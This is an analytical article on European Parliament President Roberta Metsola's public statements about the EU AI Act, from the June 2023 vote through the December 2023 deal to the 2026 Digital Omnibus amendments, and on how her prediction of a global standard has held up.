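# Roberta Metsola's reaction to the December 2023 agreement on the EU AI Act

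## Metsola and the AI Act before the December 2023 deal

Roberta Metsola, a centre-right Maltese politician, has been President of the European Parliament since January 2022. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Late on 8 December 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional agreement on the text. Metsola publicly welcomed the agreement, saying the law would set a global standard. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

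Metsola had already made that prediction, in nearly the same words, at a press conference in Strasbourg on 14 June 2023, the day the Parliament settled its own version of the bill.

### The President and the rapporteurs

The President chairs the Parliament's sittings and represents it inside the EU and abroad. Members elect one of their own to the post for two and a half years at a time. Laws that the Parliament makes jointly with the governments also need the President's signature. Metsola entered the Parliament in 2013 and belongs to the European People's Party (EPP). She was still President in November 2026, when she told members not to rely on AI in drafting laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*).

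An EU law like the AI Act starts as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate and adopt laws, each work out a position on it. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues. If they agree on a text, that text is the provisional agreement. It becomes law only after both the Parliament and the Council formally adopt it.

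The early stages of the AI Act took more than two years. The law firm Slaughter and May's *In the global race to regulate AI* dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022, twenty months after the proposal. The Parliament needed six more months. Its committees for the internal market and for civil liberties first had to agree on a draft, which they approved in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

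The rapporteur is the member who steers a bill through this process and negotiates it on the Parliament's behalf. The AI Act had two: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023), the official minutes of the June vote, illustrates the job. Benifei presented the compromise text and thanked the members who had worked on it. Tudorache asked colleagues for "a powerful mandate" to take into the trilogues and promised to come back with a text for them to approve. After the vote, he invoked a rule of procedure to send the file into negotiations, which he said would start that night.

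Metsola does not seem to have presided over the start of the debate the day before, since Tudorache opens his speech with "Mr President" in the transcript published by the European Parliament (2023). He used the speech to answer the question colleagues had asked him most often, whether it was too early to regulate AI. He argued that it was not, partly because hoping for companies to regulate themselves would not protect citizens. He and Benifei had the job of arguing the merits of the bill, while Metsola's was to tell people outside the Parliament what it had decided.

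### What the bill did

The Act scales its duties to the harm that a use of AI could do. Slaughter and May count three risk categories. The law forbids uses in the top category, such as social scoring, which classifies people by their behaviour and socioeconomic status. Malta Daily's *EU Parliament approves world first rules on AI* (2023) listed it among the banned systems. High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell them if they meet certain duties. For example, makers of AI for medical equipment have to disclose data and test rigorously, according to Anchorage Daily News' December report on the deal, *EU reaches deal on landmark AI bill, racing ahead of US* (2023).

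Other uses carry little more than a duty of openness. *EU parliament approves first landmark AI regulation*, a report in the investor relations trade publication IR Impact, put ChatGPT in this group. Such a chatbot would have to tell people that its content was machine-generated.

The Parliament's version went further than the Commission's. It banned predictive policing that relies on profiling, as well as emotion recognition at work, in schools and in law enforcement, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Parliament also added some everyday technology to the high-risk group, including systems that could influence voters and the recommender systems of social media companies with more than 45 million users. Fines could reach 7% of a company's annual turnover.

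Tudorache told reporters that the Parliament had chosen to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. That was only partly true of the text he was defending. It regulated chatbots lightly, but it placed duties on the makers of the large models behind them, known as foundation models and treated in the final Act as general-purpose AI models. Companies such as OpenAI and Google would have to assess risks and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data, however people used the models, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2023) reported. How to treat these models came up again in the autumn as one of the two hardest questions in the negotiations.

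### The vote of 14 June 2023

The other issue was police use of facial recognition. The Commission had proposed letting police identify people in public in real time, from their faces or other bodily features, in exceptional circumstances. The Parliament's draft banned this kind of remote biometric identification. A deal among the political groups collapsed in the week before the vote, and for some days it was unclear whether the ban would survive.

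The challenge came from the EPP, Metsola's own party. *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, lists the exceptions that the group's amendments would have restored: looking for a missing person, locating a suspect in a serious crime and preventing a terrorist threat. The chamber rejected them all, then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Benifei said that most of the EPP had backed the text in the end and that the attempt to undo the agreement had "totally failed".

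According to a notice of 12 June carried by IEU Monitoring (2023), Metsola was to join the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, at a press conference to present the outcome of the vote. It was set for 13.30, an hour and a half after voting was due to begin. An undated notice on the same site gave the time as 14.00 and listed only the rapporteurs, so Metsola may have been a late addition.

As Parliament's president, Metsola was therefore presenting the text on behalf of the whole house, although part of her own political family had just tried to weaken its most contested ban. The main press reports of the conference do not include her personal view of the ban. They quote the rapporteurs on biometrics and Metsola on broader matters.

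### What Metsola said

EFDPO's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023), a notice from a federation of data protection officers, lists a recording of the conference. There seems to be no published transcript, so Metsola's remarks have to be pieced together from press reports.

The longest account is *MEPs approved the first set of Regulations on Risk Management* (2023), from the Sofia news agency Novinite. It is useful for the order of Metsola's points but much less so for her wording, because the quotations appear to have been translated from English into Bulgarian and back. IR Impact quotes her as saying that the moment was about change and "about not being afraid of the future", while Novinite quotes her as saying that Europe cannot afford to "not worry about the future", which is close to the opposite. The English-language reports agree with one another much more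 closely and are more reliable where they overlap with Novinite.

Metsola began by praising the text. According to IAPP, she said members had worked tirelessly on a first set of rules to manage the risks of AI and develop its lawful use, and she saw no conflict between such rules and the EU's wish to lead the world in digital innovation. She said Europeans could be proud because "Europe is leading and will continue to lead in AI legislation". Novinite adds that she called the text balanced and centred on people, but acknowledged that it raised many questions about ethics, control and innovation. When she presented the result, IR Impact quotes her as saying that the Act would "no doubt be setting the global standard for years to come".

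She then made three points. One was that innovation opens up new possibilities, which legislators have to seize because Europe cannot afford to stand still.

The Hawaii Tribune-Herald quotes Metsola as saying that Europe would need "constant, clear boundaries and limits to artificial intelligence". She said the Parliament would not compromise on one thing: technical progress had to keep step with "our fundamental rights and democratic values".

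Her last point was that legislators would have to rethink the laws they pass now that access to AI was unlimited, because, in Novinite's version, "the new age of control has already begun". "Control" is probably the translator's word for scrutiny, since the speech was about legislators keeping watch over a technology, and the equivalent word in many European languages means checking or inspection more than command.

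According to Novinite, she closed by saying that emotions, will and judgement cannot be digitised. She said they belong to people, and to a Parliament that can set the tone for the world.

These remarks by Metsola are very general. She named innovation and European leadership as opportunities, but no particular benefit such as better medicine or higher productivity. She wanted to protect fundamental rights, privacy and democratic values, but named no system that threatened them. The rapporteurs were more concrete. Tudorache spoke of GPT models producing content that tells children how to harm themselves, and Benifei spoke of mass surveillance.

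Metsola's line about rights is easy to agree with as a general principle, but it does not help settle the disputes, which were over specific provisions. Access Now, a digital rights group, called the vote historic and applauded the ban on biometric surveillance. But its analyst Caterina Rodelli pointed out that the Parliament had banned no uses of AI in migration, and concluded that the EU did not mean to protect migrants' fundamental rights. The group also objected to a clause that let companies judge for themselves whether their systems counted as high-risk.

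The prediction of a global standard was bolder, and "no doubt" was strong wording at that stage. Parliament had adopted only its negotiating position. The Council had a different text, no trilogue had yet taken place, and nobody knew how the final law would treat facial recognition or large models.

It was also unclear how a European law would bind anyone outside the EU. The usual answer is the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread because companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. IAPP quotes Tudorache as saying that day that this effect "will not suffice" for AI. He argued that the technology is the same everywhere, so like-minded democracies would have to work on the rules together. But in the Parliament's press release, as reposted in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, he said that the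 Act would "set the tone worldwide". Benifei told the chamber that the vote sent a clear message to the rest of the world, and Metsola wrote on social media, "We're making history". Global influence was a shared theme in the Parliament that day, and Metsola made the most confident claim about it with her phrase "global standard".

### Which of the December phrases date from June

When the deal came in December, the Anchorage Daily News quoted Metsola calling the legislation "avant-garde" and "comprehensive". She repeated the prediction that it would be a global standard for years to come, and said Europe was taking the lead and would do it "our way responsibly".

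At least two of those four phrases date from June. The one about the global standard appears in IR Impact's report of the press conference. The other is the last line of Novinite's account, published on the evening of the vote: "It's about Europe taking the lead and we're doing it our way - responsibly". The small differences in wording are about what one would expect from translation into Bulgarian and back.

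"Avant-garde" is harder to date. The word does not appear in the June reports by Novinite, IR Impact, IAPP or the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, and neither does "comprehensive" as Metsola's description. This is weak evidence that both date from December, since none of the four reports is complete and a reporter could have taken the words from the recording. Metsola may have reused lines from June six months later, or the December story may have drawn on notes from June. The June recording would show whether she said "avant-garde" that day.

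### Into the trilogues

The first trilogue opened on the evening of the vote. The governments had agreed at the end of 2022 to allow facial scanning in public for certain police purposes, and several of them considered this non-negotiable. Benifei thought the failure of the EPP's amendments strengthened the Parliament's position in the talks. He said the Parliament did not want its negotiators to give way on mass surveillance.

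The Commission wanted a deal by the end of the year, and Tudorache thought the odds were "very good". IAPP reported that Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at Euractiv, expected the pace to pick up in July, when Spain would take over the Council's rotating presidency with the AI law as its top digital priority. Even on that timetable, the rules would not apply to companies until around 2026. Benifei wanted some of them to apply sooner, especially those for foundation models and generative AI, with the 2024 European elections in mind.

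## The December 2023 deal and what Metsola said about it

The negotiators met the Commission's end-of-year target with three weeks to spare. The last trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ran for 22 hours, but the two sides agreed only to meet again. They resumed at nine on Friday morning, Brussels time, according to Manila Bulletin's *EU strikes deal on landmark AI law* (2023), and reached a provisional agreement a few minutes before midnight. The two sessions totalled 37 hours, the same figure Thierry Breton (2023) gave that night in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, represented the Commission in the talks.

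No rule required the negotiators to finish in December, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the chaos before the European elections could have derailed a bill still open in the new year.

Benifei and Tudorache negotiated for the Parliament. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the Council's team because Spain held the rotating presidency. France, Germany and Italy had asked late in the process for changes that would have weakened parts of the bill, the Anchorage Daily News reported. The exemptions governments wanted for police and security forces caused even more trouble than the rules for the large models behind chatbots. Federico Baccini (2023) also writes in *The world's first legislation on artificial intelligence developments and uses* that the talks nearly stalled over the police exemptions.

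### What Parliament won and what it gave up

According to the European Parliament's press release on the deal, Parliament's negotiators secured two sets of duties for makers of general-purpose AI models. All of these makers must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of what they used for training. Makers of the most powerful models, those that could pose risks to society as a whole, must also evaluate their models and test them adversarially, by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, secure the models against attack, and report serious incidents and energy efficiency. Until the EU publishes technical standards, they can show compliance by following a code of practice.

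Parliament's negotiators also secured a mandatory assessment of how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, and extended it to banking and insurance. According to the S&D Group's *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, a company that uses such a system has to work out what could go wrong in the particular setting, whom it could affect and how to limit the harm.

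Parliament gave way on facial recognition. Its June text had banned police from using it to identify people in public in real time. The December deal allows this for three purposes: searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a specific and present terrorist threat; and finding people suspected of listed crimes. The list includes murder and armed robbery, but also environmental crime. A judge has to authorise each use beforehand, and police have to limit it in time and place.

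The press release calls these exceptions "narrow" and doesn't mention that Parliament had wanted none. Other accounts describe the compromise more directly. *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, says the Council resisted a full ban and got exceptions. *AI*, an article in MaltaToday, a newspaper in Metsola's home country, ran under a headline saying that MEPs "climb down".

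Parliament also lost some smaller points from its June text. It had wanted to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement as well as at work and in schools, but the press release lists only workplaces and schools. The release does not list predictive policing among the banned uses. Renew Europe, Tudorache's parliamentary group, claimed a ban on it as one of its gains, but Gibson Dunn's summary lists only "certain applications" of it as banned. The governments also obtained an emergency procedure which, according to Baccini, lets police use a high-risk tool that has not passed its assessment.

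Artigas defended these changes at the time. The Council had pressed for some uses on Parliament's ban list to be classed as high-risk instead, and she said this did not mean authorities could do whatever they liked. They would still need a court order or a rights assessment, according to *Ley mundial regulará la inteligencia artificial* (2023) from En Segundos, a Dominican news site.

The three exceptions for live facial recognition are close to the ones that the EPP, Metsola's party, had tried and failed to add in June. La Nación's *La Eurocámara aprueba negociar la primera ley sobre inteligencia artificial del mundo* (2023) reported that the EPP member Jeroen Lenaers had argued then that lawmakers should also discuss how AI can protect citizens. Six months later the governments got such exceptions into the law. On this point, the deal that Metsola welcomed in December was closer to her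 party's position than the text she had presented in June, though none of her known statements mentions this.

### Metsola's statements from 8 to 14 December

Metsola reacted on social media as soon as the negotiators had finished. She called the deal a "historic moment" and said the EU would have "avant-garde, responsible, comprehensive" legislation that would set global standards. En Segundos reported the post in Spanish translation on 9 December but did not name the network, and the full English text remains unconfirmed.

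The Anchorage Daily News story of 8 December uses two of the same adjectives in English, "avant-garde" and "comprehensive". Since both reports include those words, it is fairly safe to date them to the night of the deal. The reports also show that Metsola repeated her prediction about global standards in December, even if other parts of the English story are older.

That story came from The Washington Post. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2023) quotes part of its opening sentence and credits it to the Post. Unlike the social media post, the newspaper's text includes the words "for years to come" and a line about Europe taking the lead, which ends "we'll do it our way responsibly".

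Both additions match her remarks in June. La Nación printed the line about taking the lead the day after that press conference, so Novinite is no longer the only source for the June date. It seems somewhat more likely that the Post's reporters added quotations from June to her short post than that she repeated them, because two phrases match and En Segundos has neither. In both translations of the June remarks, Metsola said that Europe "is doing" it, but the difference in tense is too small to show which explanation is right, since "we're" and "we'll" are easy to confuse on a recording.

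It is therefore safest to date "avant-garde", "comprehensive" and her prediction of global standards to 8 December, and to treat the sentence about taking the lead as a June remark that she may have repeated.

Metsola opened Parliament's Strasbourg session the following Monday, 11 December, but it is unconfirmed whether she mentioned the deal in her opening remarks.

Her next documented mention of it came on Thursday 14 December, in a speech to the European Council, the summit of the member states' leaders, which is a different body from the Council that negotiates laws. *Speech at the European Council* (Metsola, 2023) is mostly about other subjects. She began by urging the leaders to open membership talks with Ukraine and Moldova. She then said the EU's long-term budget had been "stretched to its limit" by the pandemic, the war, energy prices and the rising cost of EU borrowing. She wanted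 the leaders to agree on a revision that would respect Parliament's powers over the budget, deal with the borrowing costs and spare the EU's flagship programmes from further cuts.

Metsola then cited the AI Act as an example of what the EU could do, reminding the leaders that "we found agreement on the world's first Artificial Intelligence Act". She also mentioned a law on critical raw materials, gas storage and electricity market reform. "We have achieved things that seemed impossible," she said, and "we can do so again."

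Metsola mentioned the deal in half a sentence of a long speech and said nothing about AI itself. The example suited her audience because the leaders in the room headed the governments that had bargained with Parliament for 37 hours the week before, and both sides had given up something they had called essential. Metsola was asking the leaders for the same kind of compromise on the budget. She was also careful to say only that the two sides had found agreement, since neither Parliament nor the Council had yet voted on the text.

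### Credit to Benifei and Tudorache

It is unconfirmed whether Metsola thanked the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, by name that week. En Segundos and The Washington Post quote only her description of the law. In her 14 December speech, she used "we" to mean Parliament and the governments together and named no negotiator. A claim that she praised either rapporteur for the December deal would need a separate source.

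The rapporteurs, Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and Tudorache of Renew Europe, did not belong to Metsola's party. But they had negotiated for the whole Parliament rather than for their groups, and they had to bring back a deal that a majority would accept a second time. Any thanks from Metsola would have recognised that work, and would not necessarily have meant that she shared their politics or liked every clause.

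The political groups claimed parts of the text more openly. The S&D Group listed requirements that companies tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and that they make sure staff understand the AI they work with. Renew pointed to the rules for general-purpose models and to stronger enforcement. Benifei called the agreement "a great victory for all of us" in his group's statement.

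Parliament's press release quotes both rapporteurs at length but does not quote Metsola. Benifei credited the success to "the European Parliament's resilience" and promised that Parliament would watch how the law worked in practice. Tudorache stressed the rules for powerful models and the protection of small companies. The speakers at the press conference that night were Benifei, Tudorache, Artigas and Breton. In June Metsola had joined the rapporteurs on the platform to present Parliament's own position, but the December text was an agreement between three institutions, and the people who had negotiated it presented it.

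### How other EU leaders described the deal

Many in Brussels used the same words that weekend. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement* (2023), Ursula von der Leyen spoke of a "historic moment" and of the first "comprehensive" legal framework for AI. "Comprehensive" also appears in the headline of the Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public, *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023). The word means that the Act covers AI across the economy, which Benifei called "horizontal", whereas earlier rules dealt with single sectors or uses.

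The leaders wanted credit for different things. Von der Leyen, the head of the Commission, recalled in her statement that she had promised an AI law when she took office, and added "we delivered". She also stressed that the Act regulated identifiable risks and gave companies legal certainty. Breton focused on industry, calling the Act "much more than a rulebook" and describing it as a launchpad for European start-ups and researchers in a global race for trustworthy AI.

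Metsola's post dealt more with the law's place in the world than with what it would do for companies or citizens, and on that subject she was the boldest of the three. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023), von der Leyen expected the Act to make "a substantial contribution to the development of global rules". That leaves room for other countries to contribute, whereas Metsola said the EU would set the standards.

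Tudorache gave the reasoning that her post lacked. He told The Washington Post that legislators in other countries often contacted him because they were looking at the European approach while drafting their own bills. He expected the Act to be "a standard, a model, for many other jurisdictions", so he thought its drafters owed it extra care. The same article cited the EU's data protection law, which had led Microsoft and others to change how they handled data outside Europe. It also reported that US senators were leaning towards a much lighter approach and that some considered the EU's too heavy-handed.

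### The objections that week

Human rights groups had been pressing Parliament not to give way on police surveillance, and on the day of the deal critics published an open letter against "dangerous and discriminatory police AI". After the deal, Amnesty International's adviser Mher Hakobyan called the lack of a full ban on facial recognition "a hugely missed opportunity". Amnesty argued that no safeguard can prevent the harm, so it did not matter how narrow the exceptions were.

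The negotiators responded by citing the safeguards. Artigas pointed to court orders and impact assessments, and Tudorache said the Act protected citizens "against any abuses of technology by public authorities". Their response addresses the charge that police could do as they pleased, but not Amnesty's objection that safeguards were not enough. Metsola described the law as a whole as "responsible", and her known statements from December do not mention facial recognition, the police or surveillance.

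Amnesty's second complaint received less attention but bears more directly on Metsola's prediction. The Act did not stop European companies from exporting systems that it banned at home as too harmful, such as tools for social scoring. Amnesty called this "a dangerous double standard". It was an odd gap to leave if the EU wanted its rules to become the world's. Neither Metsola's statements nor the rapporteurs' in the press release deal with exports.

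Industry raised the opposite objection. In *EU Clinches Deal on Landmark AI Act* (2023), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued that the EU should have paused until it understood what it was regulating. He thought bad technology was usually easier to fix than a bad law, and that Europe should try to win "the innovation race, not the regulation race". Andreas Liebl, who ran a German centre for promoting AI, told The Washington Post that some innovations would no longer be possible or worth the cost.

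Emmanuel Macron soon joined them, although France had a seat in the Council that had just made the deal. ANSA (2024) reported in January that he had complained the rules could leave European technology companies behind American and Chinese ones. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, replied in the Financial Times that the Act "won't harm innovation and research but will strengthen it", because companies would know what rules applied to them.

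Parliament's negotiators had a more practical answer in the deal's regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test a system under a national authority's supervision before they sell it. Baccini also mentions lighter obligations for smaller firms. These measures might lower the cost of complying, but nobody could know in December 2023 whether they would offset the burden Liebl described. Metsola came closest to this debate with "avant-garde" and, if she did repeat it, "taking the lead". Both phrases imply that a continent can lead by regulating, which Castro denied, but Metsola gave no argument for this in December.

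The last complaint was that there was too little to judge. The negotiators had reached a political agreement, but officials still needed weeks of technical work to produce a final text. George Washington University's note to journalists on 11 December listed questions that analysts considered open, including what the law would require on data and what it would mean for American makers of generative AI. Benifei conceded part of this when he said that "correct implementation will be key". Most of the duties would apply only after a transition period, and in November the Commission had started the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme to get companies to begin earlier. Metsola called the law comprehensive before its final wording existed, and her known statements do not mention the unfinished work.

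## What became of Metsola's prediction of a global standard

In a speech to national leaders at the start of February 2024, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EP President Metsola at EUCO*, Metsola listed the AI Act among the legislation Parliament wanted to finish before the June elections, alongside laws on medicines, violence against women and asylum. EU ambassadors endorsed the negotiated text that month, and Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

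Metsola wrote on X that she was proud of "Europe's trailblazing #AIAct" and that AI, already part of daily life, would now "be part of our legislation too", according to the Irish news site Gript. ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024) also quotes her as proud of an act that "combines leadership, innovation and the respect for fundamental rights".

Both remarks are more modest than December's, because a global standard needs others to follow it and blazing a trail does not. This time the Commission made the bigger claims. Breton called Europe a "global standard-setter in AI", and von der Leyen, who had been more careful than Metsola in December, called the rules "a model for reliable AI all over the world". Still, one post and one short quotation are too little to show that Metsola had given up her prediction.

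*The EU's new AI Act could have global impact* (2024), a comment published the same day by the London foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, warned that it was "by no means guaranteed" that the Act would set global norms. China was writing its own rules and technical standards, and spreading those standards abroad through exports such as self-driving vehicles. Britain and the United States had put growth first and might not want to alienate industry. The comment was more confident that the Act would have a weaker influence, by drawing attention everywhere to the risks of AI in surveillance, health, education and policing.

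### Do companies apply the rules worldwide?

Metsola never explained how the Act would become a global standard. Through the Brussels effect, companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two, and other governments may copy the law. Either can happen without the other.

The precedent for companies is the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law. Chatham House noted that within two years Meta and Microsoft had updated their services, although it is still debatable how much privacy improved, since users got many consent pop-ups.

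For the AI Act, the best evidence is how the makers of large models have responded. Their duties began in August 2025, a few weeks after the release of a code of practice that helps them show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the big Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

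That is a good result for a voluntary European document, given that most of those companies are American. The code also has effects outside Europe, because much of it applies to the model itself. If a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in the EU, it has also tested the model its American customers use. But several of the signatories already had safety policies, so it is hard to know how much of their testing is due to the Act.

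The copyright rules reach further, and some in industry object to that. Euronews (2025) reported that when the Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, one group complained that the proposal left "problematic wording on the extraterritoriality of copyright provisions" in place. The complaint suggests that companies expect the rules to affect what they do outside Europe and that they will lobby to prevent this.

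Other companies have treated Europe separately, and some have slowed or paused the release of AI features there, at least partly because of the Act. This is the reverse of what Metsola predicted, since users elsewhere get the product without the European rules while Europeans wait. Holding back a feature in one region is easier than training a separate model for that region, so the Act probably has more worldwide effect on how companies build models than on the products they sell.

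There is almost nothing to measure yet for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, because the EU postponed the duties days before they were due to start in August 2026.

### Have other governments copied it?

South Korea's general AI law is the clearest case of one that resembles the Act. Parliament passed it in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Like the Act, it singles out "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, requires companies to label generated content, and makes large foreign providers appoint a representative in the country. However, the Korean law bans no uses of AI outright, and much of it is about promoting the industry. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, while the most serious breaches of the EU Act can cost a company 7% of its worldwide turnover.

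Brazil's bill is closer to the EU Act. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies bans some uses, puts duties on high-risk ones and allows fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover. It also requires AI companies to pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which the EU does not.

Legislators in both countries used the European idea of sorting AI by risk but changed the rules that follow from it. The EU did influence them, which fits Tudorache's account of foreign legislators contacting him for advice. But a company that complies with the Korean law could still be far from complying with the EU's, so the EU's law has not become a global standard in the strict sense.

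The United States has not followed the EU's lead. In April 2026 Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs and migration, defended the Act at a conference in San Francisco against the charge that it stifles innovation. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), he said it provided "guardrails" that build trust. Axios contrasted Europe's single set of rules with the American state-by-state approach. Brunner was arguing for investment in Europe, which was a more modest case than Metsola's 2023 prediction of a global standard.

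The American position matters more than most because so much of the technology comes from the United States. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that when von der Leyen set out a vision of Europe shaping the AI race in September 2026, some members of Parliament were sceptical because most of the leading developers are based elsewhere. That objection is weaker than it sounds, since many of those developers signed the code because they want to sell in Europe. But the EU has this leverage only as long as companies think its market is worth the trouble of complying.

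On 12 November 2026 Parliament passed a resolution on AI in democracy and public administration by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that the resolution calls for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. Such an agreement would go further than other countries copying the EU's rules. In June 2023 Tudorache doubted that the Brussels effect would be enough, and his view now looks like a better forecast than Metsola's.

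### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has meanwhile amended the law that Metsola predicted would become a global standard. The Commission proposed the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The majority was still large, but more than three times as many members abstained as in March 2024. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and it was in force by 29 July, when Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, listed the changes.

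The main change is to the timetable:

| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A regulatory sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026, after a grace period |

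The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also describes several substantive changes. A "safety component" now means only AI whose failure could harm people or property, so a feature that merely assists the user no longer automatically counts as high-risk. Companies may process personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Some exemptions for small firms now extend to somewhat larger ones.

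Machinery is the most disputed item. Machine makers now have to follow only the EU's machinery rules, and the Commission is to add AI requirements to those rules later. For medical devices, toys, lifts and boats, EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a more cautious solution, in which the EU can limit the Act's application where a sector's own law already has similar AI requirements.

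The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links this ban to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban takes effect in December 2026 and brings the number of banned practices to nine.

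Supporters say the delay was practical. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet the high-risk duties were not ready, so companies would have had to guess how to comply. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says the changes will make the Act easier for businesses while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. *Agreement reached* (2026), from Metsola's EPP Group, presents the deal as proof that "politics can move just as quickly as technology". Some in industry wanted more. *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), published in February by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had urged lawmakers to pass the postponement quickly and then take their time over deeper reform.

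Opponents saw the AI omnibus as deregulation. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the original proposal was "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". The digital rights network EDRi asked Parliament to reject the final deal. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) points out that some of the Act's most important safeguards had not yet started to apply, and argues that the EU should have provided guidance, money and enforcement instead.

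In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani, two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The AI Act would have placed specific duties on the brake's manufacturer, covering matters such as data quality and cybersecurity. The machinery rules do not yet contain equivalent duties, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Manufacturers can follow standards developed under the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani respond that a standard explains how to meet a legal duty and cannot create one.

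In its summary, Parliament promises "an equivalent level of health and safety" for machinery. That may be true in 2028, but it is hard to see how it is true now. Supporters of the general delay have the better argument, at least if the standards really were as late as they say. But the delay harms people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly during the extra sixteen months, and they had no part in making the standards late.

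The Omnibus bears on Metsola's prediction because it postpones the high-risk duties, which are the centre of the Act. No other government can yet see how these duties work in practice, and no company has to comply with them at home, let alone abroad. An undated IAPP opinion article calls postponement "a loss of nerve at the very moment Europe needs genuine leadership". A foreign legislator considering the European model might well wait to see what is left of it.

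The Omnibus, however, largely preserves the duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that has affected foreign companies most. It also puts the EU's AI Office in sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and lets the office inspect the company's premises. The Omnibus therefore somewhat strengthened the part of the Act with the best claim to being a global standard. The European Commission still says on its AI Act page, updated since the change, that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

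### Metsola on AI and regulation since the vote

Metsola's tone changed within months of the vote. In October 2024 Euronews (2024) quoted her as worried that Europe could have "the first ever piece of legislation" and yet be restricting itself, if the law was "going to stifle innovation and creativity". She didn't name the AI Act in the quotation, but she very probably meant it, since she had called it the world's first in December 2023. She now thought strict rules might conflict with leadership in innovation, though she had seen no conflict in June 2023.

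She went further in a keynote speech in May 2025, which the European Parliament's *Metsola calls to "re-launch Europe as a global power"* described as a call for a Europe with "less regulation and more innovation". That speech was about the economy in general and is little evidence of her view of any one law.

Metsola's known remarks on the Omnibus are brief. On 19 March 2026 she told national leaders that Parliament would adopt its position on "simplifying AI rules" the following week, according to the text reposted by Roadblock Radio (2026). The Maltese business site MaltaCEOs reports that in the same speech she wanted Europe to be "ready – and able – to take risks" and said that simplification needed measurable results. In June, in *Metsola to EU leaders*, she listed the agreement on AI rules among the things Parliament had delivered. It is unconfirmed whether she regretted the delay or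 had a view on machinery.

Metsola gave her fullest statement of the balance she wanted in Florence in the spring of 2026. In *Europe needs a new ambition*, she said of AI that "standards must and will be protected", but then spent longer on the opportunities. She cited a projection that AI would do more for labour productivity than anything since electricity, and warned that "if we hesitate here, others will not." In 2023 she had named no particular economic benefit. She then said "We cannot let fear dictate our pace", which is close to her remark at the June 2023 press conference about not being afraid of the future. She had used the earlier remark to introduce a new law, whereas in Florence she was arguing for simplifying how Europe does business.

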